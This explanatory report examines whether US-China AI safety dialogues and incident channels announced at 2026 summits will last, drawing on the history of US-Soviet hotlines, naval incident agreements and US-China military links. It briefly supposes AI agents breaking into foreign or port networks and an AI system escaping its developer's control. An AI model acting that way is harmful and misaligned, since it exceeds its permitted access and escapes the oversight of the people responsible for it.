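# AI safety talks between great powers and the durability of summit agreements

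## What counts as a lasting result of a summit

Since 2023 the United States and China have used summits (meetings of heads of state or government) to announce official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The subjects have ranged from military uses of AI to the dangers of the most capable commercial systems. Rival powers have long held similar talks about the weapons and accidents most likely to draw them into conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first direct hotline in 1963 to reduce that risk.

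AI talks between great powers have proved easier to start than to continue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president, but the dialogue then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counted more than two years without another official round. Later, in September 2026, President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The AI item is seventh in the list published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). It is three sentences long and does not name an office, define an incident or set out a procedure.

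Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would be grave enough for the U.S.-China AI safety channel, or what notice each side would give. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, he read the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Both readings are reasonable on the day of an announcement. Choosing between them requires evidence that the summit created a standing arrangement with responsible offices, a procedure, and meetings that go ahead without the leaders. That evidence has to consist of deliverables, meaning results outsiders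 can check, such as a text, a named office, a meeting held or a message sent.

### Some terms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments, Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts, some of them former officials, and Track 1.5 mixes officials with outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes one round of a Track 2 series that the center co-hosts. More than 30 people, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, met in Dubai in November 2025 and worked through scenarios to clarify what each side means by "loss of control". The round took place during the gap in official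 talks, which shows that expert dialogue can continue through a freeze between governments, although its participants cannot commit a government to anything.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting either side's forces. The AI incident channel belongs in this category because it doesn't require either country to give up a model or a weapon.

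Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the term covers different models from year to year. Their risks were on the agenda before the Washington visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Export controls are government limits on selling or renting out technology abroad, and here they mostly concern the advanced chips used to train and run frontier models. They affect durability because either government can tighten its controls during talks and give the other a reason to walk out. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the issues the two sides still have to address.

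"Strategic stability" needs the most care because it has two meanings. In arms control, it describes a state in which neither side gains by striking first. In Chinese statements of 2026, it is a broader label for steady relations. In Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026), Xi said such a relationship involves more contact between government departments and cooperation on matters from investment to keeping AI under human control. Washington has adopted the phrase too. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued after the Beijing summit in May, the two presidents agreed on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Readers who assume the arms-control meaning will wrongly infer that the two governments made a nuclear commitment in these texts.

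### From a remark to a treaty

Governments can record the outcome of a summit in several forms, and the form determines what a later president must do to escape it.

The weakest kind of summit result is a remark by an official. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts that after the May 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols", while China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue. The word "protocols" suggests agreed procedures, whereas a dialogue may be only a conversation. Bessent's remark does not bind his successors or Beijing.

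A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, which the other side has not approved. It carries more weight than a remark because the government that published it stands behind the wording. In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, pointed to a second round of AI talks, which never took place.

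Separate readouts are better evidence when their wording matches, because matching sentences usually mean that negotiators agreed on them beforehand. The September 2026 clauses, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, nearly match. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and placed the next exchange "by" November where Beijing placed it "in" November. A meeting in October would therefore have satisfied only the American text.

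Matching texts still do not legally bind a leader's successor. They work because breaking them is embarrassing, and repetition can add to their weight. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for the US Congress, cites a Senate committee that complained in 1969 of "commitment by accretion", in which a series of presidential declarations, none binding alone, together come to feel binding as a matter of honour.

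A memorandum of understanding puts the commitment into one document that both sides adopt. China's September list includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude one on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* groups such memoranda with joint statements and declarations, as texts that typically contain political but not legally binding commitments. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, settled on a definition of such documents. Its chair explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) that they are written agreements that do not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a non-binding text may help to show how states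 understand a treaty they already have.

A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. Mulligan notes that US regulations generally presume an international agreement to be binding unless it contains an express provision to the contrary, so drafters choose their words accordingly. NOAA's *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for staff of the US ocean and weather agency, treats "shall", "agree" and "commit" as possible signs of an intention to be bound. It treats "intend", "expect" and "should", along with nouns such as "arrangement" and "mechanism", as signs of the opposite. China's AI clause is mixed by this standard, since it uses the verb "agree" but calls the actors "sides", which the guidance lists as non-binding language. A new president can abandon a non-binding memorandum without asking Congress. Donald Trump did this in 2018 with the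 Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration had made and treated as a political commitment.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, although the president concludes it without the Senate's consent. Mulligan finds it generally accepted that a president may also end such an agreement alone if it rested on the president's own constitutional authority. Where Congress authorised the agreement by statute, the statute can set the terms of exit. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization required one year's notice of withdrawal. The first Trump administration gave notice in 2020, and Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before the year was up. The notice period kept the United States in the organization until a new president could reverse the decision, but it could not stop a determined president, and Trump began a new withdrawal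 in 2025.

A treaty in the American sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and then ratification by the president, but it does not bind later presidents tightly. The Constitution does not say how the country leaves a treaty, and during the twentieth century presidents came to do so on their own. When members of Congress sued to stop President Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who holds the power. A federal court dismissed a similar suit in 2002 over President George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the president left the Open Skies Treaty.

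A treaty makes leaving politically harder and usually slower, but it does not prevent it, and legal form alone is rather weak evidence that an arrangement will last. These rules also apply only to the United States. Xi has been China's president since 2013, so no Chinese successor has yet had to decide whether to keep an AI arrangement.

### The durability test

Research on earlier US-China channels gives some idea of what to look for instead. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Outsiders can check the first two conditions fairly easily, but they can only infer the third from what governments do. The durability test therefore relies on published texts and observable conduct. It puts six kinds of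 evidence in order, from the easiest to produce to the hardest:

1. Both governments publish the same commitment.
2. Each government names a responsible office.
3. A written procedure sets out what triggers contact, who acts and how fast.
4. Working meetings take place on the agreed dates, without the leaders.
5. The two sides use the arrangement in a real incident.
6. The arrangement survives a change of leader, or resumes after a suspension.

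The order is an editorial judgement, and no government applies it as a standard. Each kind of evidence can also exist without the one before it. For example, two governments might handle a crisis well over a communications line without ever having published the procedure for using it.

A named office matters because when an official leaves, a successor takes over and the office keeps its budget and contact details. It also matters whether the two offices are real counterparts. Brookings calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

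The written procedure is probably the hardest document to draft for AI. Military officers can usually agree on what a collision at sea is, whereas the term "AI incident" might cover a stolen model, an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, or a laboratory test that alarmed the lab's own staff. Godek and Elmgren propose that a standing dialogue develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Without shared definitions, an official who learns of a problem at night has to guess whether it warrants a call. The procedure also needs a time limit, because otherwise a country can send a warning after the harm has occurred and still be counted as cooperating.

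Working meetings held on the agreed dates are evidence that a summit agreement is lasting, because they show that officials have instructions and staff time. A session on the margins of the next summit is weaker evidence, because the leaders' presence creates pressure to announce something. Use of the agreement in a real incident is the strongest evidence of the three. A government that reports its own failure to a rival accepts embarrassment, and perhaps some risk to its secrets, for an uncertain benefit.

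Surviving a change of leader comes last because a new president often has political reasons to drop a predecessor's projects. Resuming after a suspension deserves equal weight because somebody has to decide to restart the arrangement, whereas in calm conditions it can run for years out of habit.

### Limits of the test

American law now requires the government to disclose many international arrangements, but some channels still work in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department must send Congress each month the texts of binding agreements and of non-binding ones likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, and must publish many of them. The law exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and it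 is unclear whether it covers unwritten non-binding understandings. An incident channel between two defence ministries could therefore have a detailed procedure that no outsider sees. The lack of a published text lowers confidence that an arrangement has substance, but does not prove that it has none.

A channel may also go unused because nothing happened that required its use, so a lack of calls does not show whether the channel still works. Routine test calls and exercises can help show this, if someone reports them.

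The opposite error is to admire an arrangement that survives because it requires nothing of either side. Officials can meet every spring and read out prepared positions, and a new president will have little reason to cancel the meetings. Survival is stronger evidence of durability when the arrangement has lasted through a serious strain, such as an awkward disclosure or a new round of export controls.

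Durability also differs from usefulness. The Geneva talks fail the durability test because they ended after one meeting. Yet in November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Whatever part the Geneva meeting played in that, a useful result can follow a short-lived dialogue. Talks can also continue for decades without producing one.

### An invented example

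In this invented example, the presidents of Norland and Estria meet on 3 March. The next day, both governments publish the same sentence: "The two sides will open a line for serious AI incidents, run by Norland's Interior Ministry and Estria's Cyber Agency, whose officials will meet by 1 June."

On that day the announcement already includes a shared commitment and two responsible offices, which is more than many real announcements do. It sets no procedure, because it doesn't define "serious" or give any official a deadline for making a call. On 28 May the officials meet without either president, so one working meeting has taken place on time.

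In August an AI agent belonging to a Norland company breaks into the computers of an Estrian port. Norland's ministry telephones the Cyber Agency nine days later. The two sides have now used the line in a real incident, which is significant. But without a written time limit, neither side can show whether nine days was prompt or too long.

The following year, Estria elects a president who campaigned against the deal. If the new government's officials attend the next meeting, the arrangement has passed the hardest part of the test. If they postpone it for a policy review that never ends, and nobody at the Cyber Agency answers the telephone, the arrangement has lapsed, even though neither government has withdrawn from it.

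## US-Soviet and US-Russian channels, 1963-2026

For more than sixty years, Washington and Moscow have run channels meant to prevent accidental war. Some kept working through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the shooting down of a Korean airliner and the war in Ukraine. Others closed in a crisis or ended with the treaty they served. A common conclusion from this history is that narrow operational channels outlast broad political dialogues. If that is right, the AI incident channel of September 2026 is more likely to last than the AI dialogue announced alongside it.

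### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Both governments had already proposed faster communications, but only as part of much larger disarmament plans. The Soviet proposal could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's programme, according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. In December 1962 the United States proposed a direct link between the capitals as one of several measures that the two sides could adopt singly or together. Negotiators signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis.

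The main text of the hotline agreement is only a few sentences long. It makes each government responsible for keeping the link running on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. An annex covers the equipment. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Its main wire ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters, with a year's spare parts. The annex also divides the rental of the wire, specifies who prepares the coding tapes, and requires each government to designate an agency to run its end.

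Although the document is called a memorandum, it uses "shall" throughout and entered into force on signature, which are signs of a binding agreement. It does not define an emergency. The American paper of December 1962 had argued that listing in advance every situation in which the leaders might use the link was neither necessary nor desirable. The omission did little harm because the users were heads of government, who can recognize a grave matter without a rule.

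The hotline was first put to serious use on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were heading to the area to investigate. The official history illustrates the hotline's value by noting that it prevented misunderstandings about US fleet movements, and records that the line was used again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

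Kennedy (1963) called the direct communications link "a limited but practical step" and hoped that wider agreements would follow. The link lasted through several periods when the two governments could not reach wider agreements. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines so that leaders could send each other maps and charts. The two governments signed it in July 1984, some months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the nuclear arms talks in Geneva.

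### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were bumping into one another, and their aircraft were making threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to an account by the Federation of American Scientists. The formal negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion between naval staffs who avoided political publicity. The announcement of President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow also gave the talks urgency and legitimacy, according to a book review published by Air University, the US Air Force's college. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

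The agreement governs how commanders behave near the other side's forces. They must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's vessels or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft, and complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals. The navies meet once a year to review incidents.

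The 1973 review, the first of the series, led to a protocol that banned simulated attacks on non-military ships. It also began a habit of candour. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, the American admiral, John Weinel, falsely told his counterpart that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Winkler (2016) relates in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the Soviet admiral took this for honesty and praised Weinel to everyone he met.

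The annual reviews faced a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, the United States alleged that the Soviets violated the agreement six times in eight days while the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) credits a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, with the argument that saved the meeting. Cifrino warned that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the accord, and said that the review was itself the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow on time but declined the grander social events.

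This plainer format continued under President Ronald Reagan. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when patterns of Soviet harassment came up at a review, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers objected. These changes in both navies' conduct at sea are better evidence that the format worked than the cordial tone of the meetings.

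On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested as the agreement prescribed, and the commander of its Pacific fleet recalled that the harassment ended. In Winkler's account, an American participant in the 1984 review found the Soviet officers anxious to repair the damage. Another delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

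The reviews broke down in 1985 over a shooting on land. In March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger responded by cancelling the social programme for that summer's review, over the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state. The Soviet side then pulled out. That June, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* blamed him for risking a contact of proven value. The meetings later resumed. The episode shows that a senior politician who wants to send a message can disrupt a channel run by specialists.

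The agreement reduced dangerous encounters but did not end them. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's book, notes that Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the United States and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. The agreement's rules do not apply in territorial waters. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

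### The Standing Consultative Commission

In December 1972 the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about compliance with that year's arms agreements, chiefly the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its delegations met in private in Geneva, normally at least twice a year. Because the meetings were private, each side could raise a suspicion without publicly accusing the other, and could change a practice without admitting fault. The commission settled several disputes this way during the 1970s. In one, Soviet officials complained that the covers American crews had placed over missile silos during construction hid the silos from Soviet satellites.

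A dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, showed how little the commission could do when one side did not want to comply. American officials raised the radar in the commission after US satellites detected it in 1983, because the treaty restricted where each side could build radars of that kind. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and by then many in the Reagan administration had come to see the commission as a place where complaints went unresolved. It kept meeting through several changes of leader in both countries, until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and left it with nothing to supervise.

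### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Heads of government use the hotline in emergencies, while the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, handle routine messages. Members of Congress first proposed the centers in 1982, and the Reagan administration established the American one in 1987 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). John Warner, by then a senator, was one of the main sponsors. The US center is part of the State Department and has staff on duty around the clock.

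A notification is a short message in an agreed format. The best known type, established by a May 1988 agreement, covers launches of long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines. At least 24 hours before a launch, the sender gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload should come down. An officer who then sees a missile on radar can check it against the notice. Later treaties added many more types of message. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or about forty a week. With that much traffic, staff on both sides find out quickly if the link fails.

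In April 2022, two months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia tested its new Sarmat missile, and the Pentagon said Moscow had properly notified it, according to DW's *Russian ICBM test 'not deemed to be a threat'* (2022). Early in 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped supplying data on its forces, but promised to keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which did not depend on New START. The Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov would not say whether the older agreement covered every test that New START had.

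### Cyber warnings through a nuclear channel

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin met at the G8 summit in Northern Ireland and announced the first US-Russian confidence-building measures for cyberspace. Under these measures, the two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could send urgent questions about a cyber incident through the risk reduction centers. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

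Using the centers saved time because the equipment, the staff and the habit of answering already existed, but it did not give the two governments a shared standard for when to send a message. A missile launch has a date and a location, whereas a state may discover a cyber intrusion months late and be unsure who was responsible. Relations also deteriorated within a year. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the joint presidential commission that housed a new working group on cyber threats.

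The main reported use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. American newspapers reported the following month that the Obama administration had sent Moscow a message through the centers about hacking directed at the election. The channel therefore still worked three years on, during a serious quarrel. It is much less clear whether the message changed anything. American officials saw no major cyberattack on voting systems on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it had planned one. Stolen Democratic emails kept appearing in public until the eve of the vote. Under the durability test, this counts as use in a real incident. But the United States was accusing Russia of a deliberate act, and a channel designed to clear up misunderstandings can do little when the two sides already understand each other well enough.

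### The strategic stability dialogue of 2021

Joe Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and announced a "strategic stability dialogue" to lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Ryabkov led the delegations, which met in July and September. In September they agreed to form two expert working groups, one on principles and objectives for future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a heading broad enough to include non-nuclear weapons.

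This was a good start for a summit promise. The leaders had issued a joint text, senior officials had met twice within four months without them, and the work had a structure. A third meeting followed in January 2022, while Russian troops were massed on Ukraine's border. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded that February. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* reported that by June a senior American official found it "almost impossible to imagine" how the dialogue could resume before New START expired.

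When the United States later proposed new nuclear talks, Russia refused. The White House official Pranay Vaddi complained that Moscow had not even made a counterproposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) describes the wider pattern, in which arms control has become harder to keep separate from other disputes, partly because Washington suspended the dialogue and partly because Moscow has used arms control to put pressure on American policy. Each government has therefore been willing to withhold talks about nuclear danger over other disputes.

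### What still operates after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally and that the United States had not replied.

Launch notices appear to have survived. On 12 May 2026 Russia tested the Sarmat again, and the Kremlin's spokesman told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Moscow had sent the necessary notifications to the United States and others. TASS added that such notices pass through the Russian risk reduction center. This is Moscow's account, but AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026) reported it and included no American denial. In November the Congressional Research Service found that Russian officials were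 still affirming their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication. Those affirmations are also the best recent public evidence about the hotline, whose traffic the two governments do not publish.

The commitment is conditional. In Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*, an interview given before New START expired, Ryabkov said that Russia still honoured two agreements, on notices of missile launches and of major strategic exercises, and that their future also depended on American conduct. The notices required only by New START have ended. Schneider, a critic of Russia's record, told The Washington Times (2026) the day before the treaty expired that "we don't get notifications". That was a fair description of New START, but it does not apply to the separate 1988 agreement on missile launches.

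The status of the Incidents at Sea Agreement is less clear. The navies held their yearly consultation in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), and neither seems to have announced another since the invasion. The rules formally remain in force, but without these consultations the navies lack the procedure they used to correct each other in the 1980s.

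Senior-level contacts between the two militaries have resumed, at least in name. On the day New START expired, the US European Command announced that high-level dialogue would restart. CBS News reported that the agreement came while the command's head was in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war in Ukraine. An emergency line between the militaries had stayed open during the break, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. The Moscow Times' *The US and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (2026) found the announcement vague about who would be in charge on either side. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks.

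### Do narrow channels last longer?

Two comparisons support the claim well. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set aside the SALT II arms treaty, but the naval review went ahead on schedule four months later. After the invasion of Ukraine, the strategic stability dialogue stopped, but launch notices continued. The governments and the crisis were the same in each comparison, so the difference is at least partly due to the channels.

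A narrow, operational focus seems to help channels last, but it does not fully explain which ones survive. Contacts between soldiers are among the most operational forms of diplomacy, and in the 2000s the European Command's yearly plan listed about 100 events with Russian counterparts. The Moscow Times notes that the United States had cancelled the last of the command's dialogue activities by the end of 2021, before the invasion. New START's inspections and data exchanges were narrower and more technical than anything in the strategic stability dialogue, but Russia halted them too. The revival of military contacts in 2026 grew out of high-level political talks about Ukraine, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

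A channel's legal footing also partly explains whether it survived. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the hotline nor the risk reduction centers arose as part of a formal treaty. These channels therefore did not automatically end when the treaties did. The Standing Consultative Commission and the New START notices did depend on treaties. Who benefits from a channel matters too. A government that gives notice of a missile test protects itself, because its rival is less likely to mistake the test for an attack. It has that motive even when no goodwill remains. Inspections mostly benefit the side doing the inspecting, so the side being inspected is tempted to stop them.

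Sceptics can reply that fear of nuclear war alone created and sustained the channels, and that their design was secondary. There is good evidence for this. The hotline followed directly from the Cuban crisis. The Air University review says the Soviets welcomed the naval talks apparently because they feared that young, inexperienced officers might set off a superpower confrontation. On this view, copying the form of these arrangements for AI would not reproduce the fear that sustained them.

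The objection explains why the channels began better than it explains why some lasted and others did not. The strategic stability dialogue and the New START inspections both concerned nuclear war, yet both stopped. Shared fear was probably necessary but not enough. For AI, the bigger difficulty may be the content of the messages. A launch notice describes a planned event that the sender wants the other side to understand, whereas a report that an AI system has escaped its developer's control would describe an unplanned event that the sender may not yet understand and has reasons to hide.

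It is also uncertain how far lessons from the US-Soviet and US-Russian channels apply to China. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, considered the US-China relationship fundamentally different from the US-Soviet one, which developed under the threat of mutual nuclear destruction. He acknowledged that many observers see the US and China's dependence on each other's trade and finance as an economic equivalent of that threat. The 1998 US-China maritime agreement gives some indication of whether such dependence is enough to make a channel work.

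## US-China military and cyber channels, 1998-2023

Between 1998 and 2015 the United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement and two memoranda on military conduct, and set up hotlines between their presidents and defence ministries and a cybercrime dialogue with its own hotline. Most of these had written texts and responsible offices, but the arrangements have worked poorly in emergencies and often stopped when relations worsened. The cyber dialogue is the nearest precedent for the AI talks because, like them, it grew out of a presidential promise about a fast-moving technology. It also faced a change of American president within sixteen months.

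### The maritime agreement

US Defense Secretary William Cohen and China's defence minister, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The agreement (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998) provides for annual meetings of two or three days, which the two countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation. Working groups of specialists study questions that come up at the annual meeting and report back to it. The two sides can also agree to hold a special meeting about a particular concern at sea.

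The 1998 agreement commits the US and Chinese militaries only to consult. Its suggested topics are practical, such as search and rescue, or how ships should communicate when they meet. It contains no rules of conduct, unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, which barred captains and pilots from certain actions near the other side's forces. The US and China must both approve every agenda item, so either can block a subject. The discussions are confidential apart from an agreed summary, and either side can leave on three months' notice.

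Consultation was a limited means of settling a legal dispute. The United States holds that foreign forces may operate freely and gather intelligence in a country's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. China objects to foreign military surveillance there. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the agreement as an American attempt to narrow this difference through talks while the US Navy continued to operate in the zone. The two countries also had unequal reasons to want safer encounters. American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other across several oceans, but in 1998 only American forces patrolled off the other country's coast.

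### The 2001 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan Island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The presidents already had a direct line, which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced in 1998 as a way for leaders to communicate "rapidly, directly and candidly", according to War on the Rocks. Nobody used it after the collision, according to Pacific Forum (2022), and Chinese officials did not answer any calls for 24 hours. John Keefe, who worked at the US embassy in Beijing, called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The American Foreign Policy Council says the ambassador waited 12 hours for a meeting at the foreign ministry. Both figures can be right if calls to other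 offices were still going unanswered when that meeting began.

The two sides did not turn to the maritime agreement until September 2001, when they held a special meeting in Guam, five months after the crew had gone home. This was a reasonable use of the agreement, which was designed for discussing incidents afterwards. But the two militaries had no procedure of their own for the first day of a crisis.

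### The defence telephone link and the 2014 memoranda

American officials concluded that they also needed a line between the defence ministries. They proposed it in the early 2000s and negotiated for years. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reported that President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007 and that Defense Secretary Robert Gates discussed it in Beijing that November. Deputy Assistant Secretary David Sedney and Major General Qian Lihua signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, according to Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* (2009). Gates tested the line in April with a brief call congratulating General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister, according to Baker's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

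The link is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. According to Fortune (2023), one capital requests a call or videoconference between senior officials on encrypted lines, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although nothing prevents an immediate conversation. On the Washington-Moscow teleprinter of 1963, by contrast, messages printed at the other end whether or not the recipient had agreed to talk. Pacific Forum found that the two militaries used the defence link regularly, but only for routine contact. They apparently did not use it in December 2016, when the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. China returned the drone five days later after talks through other channels.

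In November 2014, when President Barack Obama visited Beijing, the two defence ministries agreed on two memoranda of understanding. One provides for voluntary notice of major military activities, including changes in defence policy. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and its first detailed annex covered encounters between ships.

In September 2015, the two sides added annexes on encounters between aircraft and on crisis communication. The crisis annex, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, is meant to encourage use of the telephone link "in times of actual Crisis". It makes crisis notices voluntary, so a government that stays silent does not break it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) says the United States gave priority to a further annex on notice of ballistic missile launches. The corresponding item in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome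 list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) mentions more annexes but not missiles. The two sides had not completed a missile annex by the end of 2023, and in September 2026 they were promising another memorandum on crisis communication.

The rules for encounters did not keep pilots at a safe distance for long. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blamed the American flights.

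### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for such theft. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that Obama was ready to impose sanctions on Chinese companies and officials, which would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

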